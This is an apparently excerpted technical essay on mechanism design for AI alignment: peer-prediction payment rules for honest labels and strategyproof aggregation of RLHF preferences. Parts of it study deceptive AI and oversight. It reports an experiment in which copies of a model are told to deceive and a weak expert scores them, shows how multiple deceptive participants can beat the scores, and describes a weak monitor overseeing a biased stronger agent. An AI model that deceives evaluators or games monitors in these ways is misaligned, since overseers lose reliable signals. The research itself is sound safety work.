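Different assumptions look reasonable when the agents are AI models instead of people. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) set up a framework in which the designer doesn't know the AI agents' preferences, capabilities or information. An agent's type again includes its beliefs about the other agents, although the economists remark that present systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs. One of their examples, a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean, scores each agent's report against the other agents' reports. These side bets are easier to run with AI systems, because the designer can make the rewards arbitrarily large without spending money.

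In another of their examples, a weak monitor observes how biased a stronger AI agent is and picks a reward schedule for it from a menu. This design is already robust in one respect, because the monitor may also be biased and the designer knows only an upper limit on that bias. The menu keeps the monitor honest by including rewards for extreme actions, which the agent takes only if the monitor has misdescribed it. If useful actions run from 0 to 1 and the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, an extreme action a little above 1.56, with its mirror image below 0, is enough to make honesty the monitor's best choice. The proof assumes that the designer, the monitor and the agent each lose the squared distance between the action taken and the action they wanted, so the designer must still know how an action translates into value, even without knowing the biases.

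Bergemann and colleagues leave the broader guarantee to future work, which would design mechanisms that are robust to what AI agents can do and to what information they have about the world or each other. The paper also leaves open robust full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to be good. A developer who uses several copies of one model as labelers should probably worry about full implementation first, because the copies could easily arrive at the same bad convention without communicating.

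## Paying for honest labels without knowing what labelers expect of one another

Preference labels rarely have a right answer, so developers can seldom pay labelers for being correct. To reward care, they have little to go on except what other labelers said. Peer prediction pays each labeler according to how their report compares with other labelers' reports. Over two decades, researchers have reduced what the designer must know to do this. Some of the newer rules are stated without probabilities, but none of them works for every belief a labeler might hold.

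Ex post incentive compatible pay cannot reward honesty here. Let Alice and Bob each label a program "good" or "bad", and suppose Alice cares only about her pay. If Bob reports "bad", ex post honesty requires "good" to pay Alice at least as much as "bad" when she thinks the program is good, and at most as much when she thinks it is bad. The developer sees only the reports, so the same payments must meet both conditions and must therefore be equal. The same holds if Bob reports "good". Alice's pay then cannot depend on her own label, so honesty is neither punished nor rewarded. A scheme that rewards honesty has to use Alice's uncertainty about Bob's report, which requires assuming something about her beliefs.

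### Treating a label as a forecast

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each label as a forecast of someone else's label. The designer works out what a labeler should expect a colleague to say about a program, with one forecast for a labeler who liked it and another for one who disliked it. Alice's answer of "good" or "bad" selects one of these forecasts. The designer then scores it against Bob's answer, using a formula under which the forecast a person believes scores best on average. To prepare the forecasts, the designer must know how labelers' impressions are correlated, so the scheme is not detail-free, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025).

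Bergemann and colleagues give a two-type example of such a score for AI agents, and it fits the clinic's program easily. Half the time the program is sound. Otherwise it contains one bug, equally likely to be in the part Alice checks or the part Bob checks, and whoever checks that part finds it. A labeler who finds nothing is a high type, and one who finds the bug is a low type. Both labelers are high types with probability 1/2, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 1/4. A high type therefore believes the other labeler is also high with probability 2/3, while a low type is certain that the other is high.

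Write $\beta_r(s)$ for the probability that a type-$r$ labeler gives to a colleague of type $s$. A labeler who reports $r$ when the colleague reports $s$ receives the quadratic score

$$2\beta_r(s) - \sum_{s'} \beta_r(s')^2$$

The squares sum to 5/9 for the high type's forecast and to 1 for the low type's, which gives these payments:

| Own report | Colleague reports high | Colleague reports low |
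|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

A high type expects $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac79+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19 = \tfrac59$ from honesty and $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ from lying. A low type expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Both types therefore expect 2/9 more from honesty, which is the squared distance between their forecasts, $(\tfrac23-1)^2+(\tfrac13-0)^2$. If a labeler stood to gain 1 elsewhere from a lie, the designer could offset that gain by multiplying all the scores by 4.5. Such scaling works whenever the two types' forecasts differ at all, as with the side bets of Crémer and McLean.

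But the designer has to be right about the 2/3. Suppose a high type instead puts the chance of a high colleague at $p$. The expected payment is then $\tfrac79p+\tfrac19(1-p)=\tfrac{1+6p}{9}$ for honesty and $2p-1$ for lying, so lying is better once $p$ exceeds 5/6. At $p=0.9$, a labeler who found nothing expects to be paid 0.71 for saying so and 0.80 for reporting a bug that isn't there. A labeler doesn't need a strange belief to pass the threshold. It is enough to think that more than five programs in seven are sound, where the designer assumed one in two. So if the model that writes the programs improves and the labelers notice before the designer does, the developer will receive many false bug reports.

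### Asking labelers for the forecast

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), the labelers supply the forecasts. Each gives an answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will split, and an answer earns more if it turns out more common than people predicted. A labeler who likes program B will usually take that as some evidence that others like it too, and so will expect B to be more popular than colleagues predict on average. That labeler therefore expects to earn more by answering honestly, and the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities.

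Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives its payment formula. Suppose Bob puts the probability that a colleague will say "good" at $p$. The developer raises Bob's prediction by a fixed amount if Alice says "good" and lowers it by the same amount if she says "bad". Alice's pay depends on how well the adjusted prediction $p'$ fits the answer of a third labeler, Carol. (Alice earns a separate score for her own prediction.) If Alice thinks Carol will say "good" with probability $q$, her expected score is $q^2-(p'-q)^2$. She therefore wants $p'$ as close to $q$ as possible, so she should say "good" exactly when $q$ is above $p$.

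Suppose Bob's prediction is $p=0.6$ and the adjustment is 0.1. If Alice likes the program and $q=0.7$, "good" earns her 0.49 and "bad" 0.45. If she dislikes it and $q=0.5$, "good" earns 0.21 and "bad" 0.25. Alice never sees Bob's prediction, so the argument has to work for every number he might give. It works if they share a prior, because Bob's prediction is then what Alice would have predicted with his information, and her good impression can only raise it. But if she thinks Bob is an optimist who predicts 80% for everything, her $q=0.7$ is below his $p=0.8$, and she earns more by calling a program she likes "bad".

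The designer no longer has to know the common prior, although the labelers must still share one. The scheme works on a single task but requires an extra question on every item.

### Comparing answers across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh dropped the extra question in 2013 and used extra tasks instead. Here are Alice's and Bob's honest labels on six programs, where Bob is the less thorough of the two:

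| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Bob | good | good | good | good | good | bad |

Under output agreement, Alice earns one dollar each time her label matches Bob's. Her honest labels match his on four of the six programs, for an average of $0.67 per program. If she labeled every program "good" without opening a file, she would match on five and average $0.83.

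The multi-task rule subtracts the rate of matches that would happen anyway, which it estimates by comparing Alice's label on one program with Bob's label on a different program. Of the 30 such pairs, 14 match, a rate of 0.47. Alice's score for honest labeling is therefore 0.67 − 0.47 = 0.20. If she always writes "good", she matches Bob at a rate of 0.83 on both the shared programs and the mismatched pairs, so her score is zero.

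Under the multi-task rule, a label has a positive expected payment when a colleague is more likely than usual to agree with it, even if agreement is unlikely. Suppose labelers flag one program in twenty, and Alice, having found a bug, thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob flagged the same program. Output agreement would pay her 0.8 on average for hiding the bug and 0.2 for reporting it. Under the multi-task rule, hiding it earns an average of 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, and reporting it earns 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15.

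Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, extends this to any number of possible answers. The developer counts a pair of answers as a match if two labelers give that pair more often on the same task than on different tasks, so one labeler's "minor bug" can match another's "serious bug". The developer has to know which pairs meet this test or estimate them from the data, but doesn't need to know what anyone believes about them.

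These rules still assume that the tasks are independent draws of one kind, that labelers treat them all alike, and that answers to the same task are correlated. Each labeler must do several tasks, and in practice dozens, because an advantage of 0.20 per task is easily lost in noise. Everyone always writing "good" is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing, whereas under output agreement it paid more than honesty.

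Kong's determinant-based scheme offers a stronger guarantee: honesty is best whatever strategies the other labelers use, as long as each of them uses the same strategy on every task. In its simplest form, the scheme takes four tasks in two pairs. A pair scores 0 if either Alice or Bob gave the same answer to both tasks. Otherwise, it scores +1 if they agree on both tasks and −1 if they disagree on both. Alice's score is the product of the two pair scores. The scheme's incentive is weaker, however. If the two answers are equally common and each labeler is right 90% of the time, the expected score is about 0.10 for four tasks, compared with 0.32 for every task under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule.

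### When labelers see more than they can report

All of these arguments assume that Alice sees only "good" or "bad", the same two options she can report. In reality her impression is more detailed, and she must decide where to put the cutoff between the two answers. Frongillo and colleagues model the impression as a number made up of a shared component and private noise, each following a standard bell curve.

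Suppose the developer pays labelers when their answers match (output agreement) and tells them to answer "good" when their impression of quality is above 0.1, where 0 is average. A labeler whose impression is 0.11 should answer "good", but part of that impression is probably noise, and the chance that a colleague's is above 0.1 is only about 48%. This labeler is therefore more likely to be paid for answering "bad". Once borderline labelers switch, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives the next few a reason to switch, and so on until everyone answers "bad" about everything. Labels don't drift if the cutoff is exactly 0, but the slightest error there starts the same kind of drift.

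The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule doesn't unravel like this. In the same model, the labelers' cutoff drifts back to 0 from any finite starting point, so they end up calling half the programs good and half bad. The developer gets informative labels but can't choose what "good" means. A clinic that wants "good" to mean "safe to run on patient records" might find that it means "better than the median program". The Witkowski-Parkes and determinant schemes settle at the same cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues recover some control by asking for three grades under correlated agreement and then merging two of them, which makes more cutoffs stable.

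### When pay depends on a cutoff

The schemes discussed so far give honest reporting the highest expected score, which is enough for a labeler whose pay is proportional to their score. But platforms often prefer to pay a bonus for scores above a threshold, or to drop labelers who score below one. Suppose Alice and Bob each label two programs and are scored by correlated agreement. If Alice honestly answers "good" and "bad" while Bob answers "bad" and "good", her score is −1. If she answers "good" twice, her score is 0 whatever Bob does. If a score of −1 would lose her the job, she may well prefer to answer "good" twice, even though her average score would be lower.

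Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for stochastic dominance, which means that honesty gives a labeler at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more pay to less, whatever the bonus scheme. They found no existing scoring method that had this property without strong assumptions, but a developer can always add the property by turning the score into a lottery. A score halfway between the lowest and highest possible becomes a 50% chance of a single fixed prize. Because there is only one prize, labelers have no bonus cutoff to aim for.

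With the lottery, pay reflects effort much less closely. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, the rate at which the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. For output agreement on 100 tasks, a single lottery divides sensitivity by 10. Running a separate lottery on each of $K$ batches of tasks recovers a factor of $\sqrt K$. Correlated agreement uses two tasks per batch, one of them only to calculate the penalty, so it remains among the least sensitive mechanisms.

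Their own proposal, enforced agreement, needs no lottery. The developer fixes in advance how many "good" and "bad" labels each labeler will have, flips randomly chosen labels until the counts meet that quota, and then pays for matches. With the six programs above and a quota of three of each, Alice's honest labels already meet the quota and earn 0.67. If she labels all six "good", the developer flips three at random, and she matches Bob half the time on average, earning 0.50. The developer can use the flipped labels only to calculate payment and keep the original labels for training.

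With two possible answers, enforced agreement is stochastically dominant as long as a colleague is more likely to say "good" when Alice saw "good" than when she saw "bad", and likewise for "bad". The developer doesn't need to know the true proportions, since an even quota also works. With three or more answers, stochastic dominance fails. In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, with 50 labelers each doing 50 of 500 tasks, enforced agreement combined with a cutoff bonus cost less than the other schemes for a given level of effort. The guarantee only compares honesty with one person's deviation. If everyone called programs 1 to 3 good and the rest bad without looking, they would all match on every program.

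### Paying for agreement on rankings

Labels for RLHF are mostly comparisons, which are easier to pay for. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay each labeler +1 for every pair of outputs that another labeler ranked in the same order, and −1 for every pair ranked in the opposite order. This is output agreement again, without penalty tasks, quotas or lotteries.

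Output agreement went wrong because labelers could often expect one answer in advance. If nearly all programs are good, Alice should say "good" even about one she thinks is bad, because her colleague will probably say "good". When she compares two programs she knew nothing about beforehand, she starts with no reason to expect a colleague to favor either one. Once she has looked at them, she can reasonably expect a colleague to prefer the one she prefers.

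The formal assumption has three parts. Before anyone looks, every output is equally likely to be the best. The probabilities don't depend on how the outputs are named. And each labeler is more likely to see two outputs in their true order than in reverse, regardless of how the labeler sees the rest. Some labelers may be much noisier than others, and the developer doesn't need to know which. Many standard ranking models satisfy these conditions, including one that reduces, for two outputs, to the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models already use.

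Under this assumption, honest ranking is stochastically dominant. A labeler can turn any dishonest ranking into the honest one by swapping adjacent items that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time. Each swap changes a single comparison to the answer colleagues are more likely to give, so it improves the labeler's chances of reaching any given score.

The method needs only one batch of outputs, but a second labeler has to rank every pair that counts, so the developer gets fewer distinct comparisons for the same money. It is also an equilibrium for every labeler to rank the outputs in the order listed, and this pays the maximum. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the outputs and rephrasing them for each labeler, so that labelers have no common order to coordinate on. Labelers then earn more if they are all honest than if they all follow any other strategy, except ranking backwards,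 which pays the same. Rephrasing a paragraph is easy, but rephrasing four thousand lines of code is hard.

The assumption excludes the labeler from the first section who prefers program B but expects 70% of colleagues to pick A. That labeler expects to earn +0.4 for saying A and −0.4 for saying B, so the rule gives them no reason to be honest. Anyone who knows their tastes are in the minority is in the same position. Chen and colleagues also tried the rule on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where tastes differ. People's actual rankings mostly earned more than random ones, but the dominance did not hold at every score.

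### Learning the correlations along the way

A peer-prediction mechanism has to assume something about how labelers' observations are correlated. Radanovic and Faltings proved in 2013 that no such mechanism can make honesty optimal for all distributions of those observations. A developer can still allow for a range of distributions, and *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) calculates what that costs.

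In their example, two labelers sort pictures of cats and tigers, which are equally common. Each labeler is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort equivalent to a payment of 0.1. They agree on 82% of pictures, so a stake of $x$, won for a match and lost for a mismatch, earns an honest labeler $0.64x$ on average. The smallest stake that covers the effort is 5/32, or about 0.16. But if the labelers are right only 80% of the time, that stake earns them 0.056 on average, too little to cover the effort of looking. A stake of 1 keeps them looking and honest at any accuracy down to about 66%. At 90% accuracy, it costs the developer 0.64 per label instead of 0.10, so in this example protecting against a wrong estimate of the labelers' accuracy raises pay more than sixfold.

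Han and colleagues reduce this cost by learning from the labelers' reports. In a warm-up phase, the developer obtains true labels from an outside expert and pays labelers for being right. From these reports, the developer estimates how often each answer from one labeler occurs with each answer from another, and sets payments that keep honesty optimal for every distribution near the estimate. The estimate improves as reports come in, and at intervals that double in length the developer recalculates the payments with a smaller safety margin. With high probability, labelers have reason to be honest throughout. The total overpayment grows with the square root of the number of tasks, apart from logarithmic factors, so with a hundred times as many tasks, the overpayment per task is roughly a tenth as large. Han and colleagues also prove that no adaptive scheme can do substantially better.

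They simulated three labelers with accuracies around 70%, three possible labels and a million tasks. In 1,000 runs, they never found a case where lying or guessing would have left a labeler better off. The warm-up took about 100,000 tasks. At the simulation's prices, checking those tasks cost roughly 300,000, compared with 900,000 for all the labelers' effort.

The scheme also assumes that labelers have stable skills, are risk-neutral, and care only about the current task. A labeler who plans ahead could misreport early to distort the estimate and earn more later. The warm-up is a bigger obstacle for preference labels because it requires buying true labels. An expert can say whether a picture shows a tiger, but there is no true label for whether program A's comments are pleasant to read.

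### Using a weak model to supply the forecasts

The 2005 scheme needed a designer who could say how likely Bob's answer was, given Alice's. For long written answers, no designer could write down such probabilities, but a language model produces them as a matter of course. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this to score AI models that answer questions (this Carroll is Micah Carroll, a computer scientist, and not the economist). A small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target, before and after reading another participant's answer, the source. The source scores

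$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target})$$

If reading the source raises the target's probability from 10% to 30%, the source earns $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the source loses about 0.69. Every participant serves as both source and target for every other participant, and the scores are summed.

If all participants and experts share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. Participants and experts may each have their own prior, provided all the priors are independent draws from one population. Let $I_0$ limit how strongly any prior can link two participants' answers, and $L_0$ how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. With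 $|\mathcal A|$ possible answers, honesty comes within $\epsilon$ of being optimal, with probability $1-\delta$, if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

$$16\,v\,\ln\!\big(v+|\mathcal A|/\delta\big), \qquad \text{where } v=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$$

In a large and varied pool, labelers no longer gain by lying to fool particular colleagues. But the pool has to be very large. For a four-option question with $I_0=L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. The theorem also doesn't help a specialist who knows that the other labelers are generalists, because the specialist's prior and theirs come from different populations.

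The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the second theorem guarantees little about it. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert of only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. Direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did better than training on a model's direct grades of each answer, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

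Peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers best when the participants were much larger than the expert, even over 100 times larger, whereas direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert must rely on the source to predict the target's answer, so it gains more from an honest source and loses more from a deceptive one than a capable expert, which can predict the answer unaided. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter expert, Mistral-7B, did so on only 53% with copies of itself. But results did not improve steadily with the gap, as a 3-billion-parameter expert managed just 44%, worse than chance, on a model more than twice its size.

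Telling honest from deceptive answers is also easier than telling right from wrong ones. The correlation between peer score and correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion one, and −0.16 with a 7-billion one. Direct judging reached 0.24 with the 7-billion expert. Averaged by subject, peer scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in the wrong direction in general knowledge (−0.56). A developer would presumably want peer scores most in subjects like the humanities, where nobody can check the answers.

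The theorems cover only one participant deviating at a time, and the scores can favour deception when more than one participant is deceptive. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, this happened once two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the scores usually still favoured honesty, and a participant who switched from honesty to deception generally did worse.

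### Why novel outputs strain every scheme

In the earlier example, groups of AI agents keep the clinic's databases in sync for months. Suppose half of these groups keep tidy logs and half damage some records, and that tidiness is independent of damage. A labeler who investigates for several days judges correctly 70% of the time whether a group does damage. Two investigators agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of groups, compared with 50% by chance, so the multi-task rule pays each of them 0.08. If both instead report whether the logs are tidy, they always agree, and the rule pays each of them 0.50.

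Honest investigation is still an equilibrium, since Alice gains nothing by reporting tidiness while Bob reports damage. Reporting tidiness is also an equilibrium, and it pays six times as much for a minute's work. Which one labelers settle on depends on what they expect of each other, which the scheme was supposed to make irrelevant. Shuffling doesn't help, because the logs are just as tidy in any order. Chen and colleagues accept that their rule would work less well where labelers can coordinate on such "cheap signals", and give the example of reviewers who rank by the authors' institutions. Frongillo and colleagues mention labels that depend on an essay's first word. The danger is greater with novel outputs than with familiar ones, because their quality is harder to see while their length and polish are just as visible.

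Labelers may also have no signal in common. If each labeler inspects a different month of the agents' work, or has a purely personal reaction to software that acts on its own, then Alice can't learn anything about Bob's impression from her own. The high and low types of the first example would then make the same forecast, so the squared distance between their forecasts would be zero, even if the payments were multiplied. The multi-task rule, the ranking rule and the log score would all pay zero on average for any answer.

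A designer can't easily fix this with data. Multi-task rules need similar tasks, and the first output of a new kind has none. Correlations estimated on short scripts may not apply to agents that run for months, and a new warm-up needs an expert who already knows which of those agents did harm. The truth serum needs only one task, but it assumes labelers share a prior about something none of them has seen before. If the labelers' signals are unrelated, a labeler on peer-based pay earns the same on average whatever they answer, as under flat pay, but the amount for each task depends on luck.

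## Combining labels so that misreporting does not pay

Suppose three labelers decide how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the trained model to be as close to their own ideal as possible. If all three report honestly and the developer takes the mean, the model gets a setting of 5. The labeler who wants 4 can get it by reporting 1, because the mean of 2, 1 and 9 is 4.

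If the developer takes the median instead, the setting is 4 and nobody gains by lying. The labeler who wants 2 can report 0 or 3 without changing the median, and a report above 4 would move it further from 2. Similarly, the labeler who wants 9 can change the median only by reporting below 4, which would move it further from 9. The rule is strategyproof, so no labeler has to guess what the others will report. However, the average squared distance between the setting and the labelers' ideals rises from 8.67 to 9.67.

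But the mean achieves 8.67 only if the labelers are honest. If all three act strategically, they settle on false reports of 0, 2 and 10, where none of them can gain by changing their report. The mean of those reports is 4, so the developer gets the same setting the median would have given.

The median can increase the loss by more than it does here. If 51 labelers want 0 and 49 want 10, the median is 0 and the average squared distance is 49, compared with about 25 under the mean. For a single setting, the median at most doubles the loss. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend this bound to rules that fit $d$ coefficients to people's reports in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. They minimize a weighted sum of absolute errors, with weights that depend only on public information, and prove that the squared loss is at most $d+1$ times the smallest possible. With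 ten coefficients the factor is 11, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller one. A lottery can lower the factor to about 1.83 if people mind an error in proportion to its size, but not if they mind it in proportion to its square. A designer therefore has to know how labelers feel about risk to get the lower factor.

### How one labeler can steer the reward

Labelers in RLHF compare whole outputs instead of choosing a number, which gives them more ways to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each output by $d$ known features, collected in a vector $\phi$, and assumes that labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum, $\theta_i \cdot \phi$. Each of $k$ labelers receives $n$ pairs of outputs, fixed in advance, and an honest labeler answers them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic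 labeler picks false weights and answers as a person with those weights would. Labelers care about their own true reward from the final model, and the developer wants to maximize the average reward across labelers. Values are private, and the developer does not pay labelers to be honest.

Program A scores 0.5 on both speed and readability, and program B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on readability. One labeler cares only about speed and another only about readability, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total picks A. If the first labeler also falsely reports a weight of −1 on readability, the two readability weights cancel. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B, and the first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

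Some developers would rather maximize the reward of the worst-off labeler, but the same lie works there too. Suppose the second labeler gives each feature a weight of 0.5. With honest reports, A gives both labelers 0.5, while B gives the second only 0.375, so the max-min method picks A. If the first labeler again claims to dislike readability, A appears to give that labeler 0 instead of 0.5, and the method switches to B.

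A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each get a reward of almost 1 from program A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B also has many blank lines, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler pretends to care about blank lines ten times as strongly as the others care about anything, a method that adds up the fitted rewards chooses B, and the true total reward falls from almost 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

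This lie would be hard to spot. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers with stronger preferences pick their favourite more reliably, so a labeler who exaggerates would look consistent. A developer who screens out inconsistent labelers would therefore keep this labeler.

Ordinary RLHF pools all the votes instead of fitting each labeler separately, which limits what exaggeration can achieve, but labelers can still manipulate it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF selects the output with the highest Borda score, the one that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Suppose three labelers rank three outputs in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two labelers who favor B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A wins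 only 6 and RLHF selects B.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. Collecting more comparisons does not help. When the best average is close to 1, the shortfall is at least $(k-1)/k$.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives every output its own feature, so that linear rewards can represent any ranking. Each voter's first choice is worth 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and every other output close to 0. The training method receives labels based on these rewards, and the output it selects wins the election. If no labeler can gain by misreporting, no voter can gain by lying in the election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule with this property must either be a dictatorship or have at most two candidates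 who can ever win.

Neither kind of rule does well. Suppose there are five labelers, and the dictator likes A best with B a close second, while the other four like B best and A least. A's rewards total about 1 and B's almost 5, but the dictatorial rule picks A. Rules restricted to two outputs fail when all five labelers want something else.

Adding randomness does not solve the problem. Gibbard showed in the 1970s that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules restricted to two outputs. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favourite that is worthless to the other four, and all five share a second choice that they like almost as much. This compromise has a total reward of almost 5, but no dictator picks it, and if there are enough possible compromises, the two-output rules will almost never pick it either. The expected total reward is again about 1.

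Choosing a dictator at random achieves $1/k$, as long as no reward is negative. Each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite outcome, so each expects at least $1/k$ of their maximum reward. Doing better requires some restriction on what labelers can want or on what the model can do.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a developer can adjust each feature independently, so that the average features of all possible policies fill a box, or hyperrectangle. The best policy for a given set of weights then pushes every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the sign of each weight matters. If the developer takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature, the majority of labelers decides whether the policy maximizes or minimizes that feature.

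The developer doesn't see the weights and has to estimate them from comparisons. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence region containing the weights that the labeler could plausibly have. Its radius shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from a logarithmic term.
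3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature. Repeat for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward it could have under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, this rule would be strategyproof. A labeler who wants more of a feature either already has the majority's support or can't win by lying, and reporting the opposite preference can only hurt. With estimated weights, an error can flip a sign, so honesty is only approximately optimal. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains no more by misreporting than

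$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $z_\pi$ is the vector of average features under policy $\pi$, and $\Sigma_i$ measures how much each feature differed within the pairs that labeler $i$ compared. $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy relies on features that hardly differed in those pairs. Labelers have less to gain from lying when each makes more comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover everything the model could do.

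The other bound is on the average reward lost relative to the best policy, $\pi^*$, when labelers are honest:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\sqrt{z_{\pi^*}^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_{\pi^*}}$$

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating weights from limited data. The same bound holds if labelers follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the other labelers do. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and exaggerating it only makes the sign easier to recognize.

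Adding labelers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, which is multiplied by $k$ even if all labelers agree. To double the number of labelers without enlarging the second term, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, estimating the weights contributes a factor of about 150.

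The first term has a more serious problem. It implies that the median approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from the assumption that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough. Suppose 60% of the population give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of +1. The mean is +0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people the developer recruits. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the median rule gives an average reward of −0.34 when +0.34 was possible. The bound needs a further assumption, such as that tastes are symmetric around the mean.

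The box matters just as much. Of the earlier programs A and B, the faster one is less readable. If three labelers have speed and readability weights of (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8), the medians are 0.7 and 0.4, which give A a score of 0.55 and B a score of 0.525. The first labeler prefers B and can get it by reporting a readability weight of 0, which lowers the median readability weight to 0.2 and A's score to 0.45. Real outputs have many such trade-offs; for example, a program cannot be both as short and as thoroughly commented as possible.

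### When labels do not cover the output

Labelers may gain the most by lying about features on which the programs they compared rarely differed. Suppose one feature is how often a program runs unattended, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and it varies independently of the other features. If the two programs in every pair differ by 1 on this feature, it adds 1 to $\kappa_i^2$. If they differ by 1 in only one pair in a hundred, it adds 100. When this feature dominates $\kappa_i^2$, the bound on the gain from lying is ten times as large in the second case, and the developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons to bring it back down.

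For the group of AI agents that keeps the clinic's databases in sync for months, the old labels may contain no relevant pair, in which case $\Sigma_i$ has no inverse. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the matrix. This makes the formula finite, but the bound on the gain is then at least as large as the largest weight a labeler may report, so it no longer rules out anything of interest. The confidence regions also include large positive and large negative weights for running unattended, so the algorithm would avoid it, whatever the labelers think of it.

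Strategyproofness needs wider label coverage than good performance does. If the best policy never runs programs unattended, the bound on lost reward doesn't depend on whether anyone compared unattended runs, but the bound on what a labeler can gain by lying does, because a false report might push the model towards them. If a developer only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, the labels need to cover only the policy that the algorithm chooses when everyone is honest.

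### Voting on one query at a time

A deployed model makes many separate choices, and labelers could vote on each of them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this idea, again with linear rewards. A query $z$ is a choice between two outputs whose features differ by $\alpha_z$, and the model picks the first with probability $p_z$. They define the model's impact as

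$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big]$$

and labeler $n$'s welfare, compared with deciding every query by a coin flip, is $\theta_n\cdot\psi$.

The designer works out which output each labeler prefers on each query, then applies any rule under which an extra vote for an output never makes it less likely. Every such rule is strategyproof, because a labeler's welfare is a sum over queries and a vote affects only its own query, so honesty is best on each one. Praising C to defeat A doesn't work here, because a false vote for C over A can't help B.

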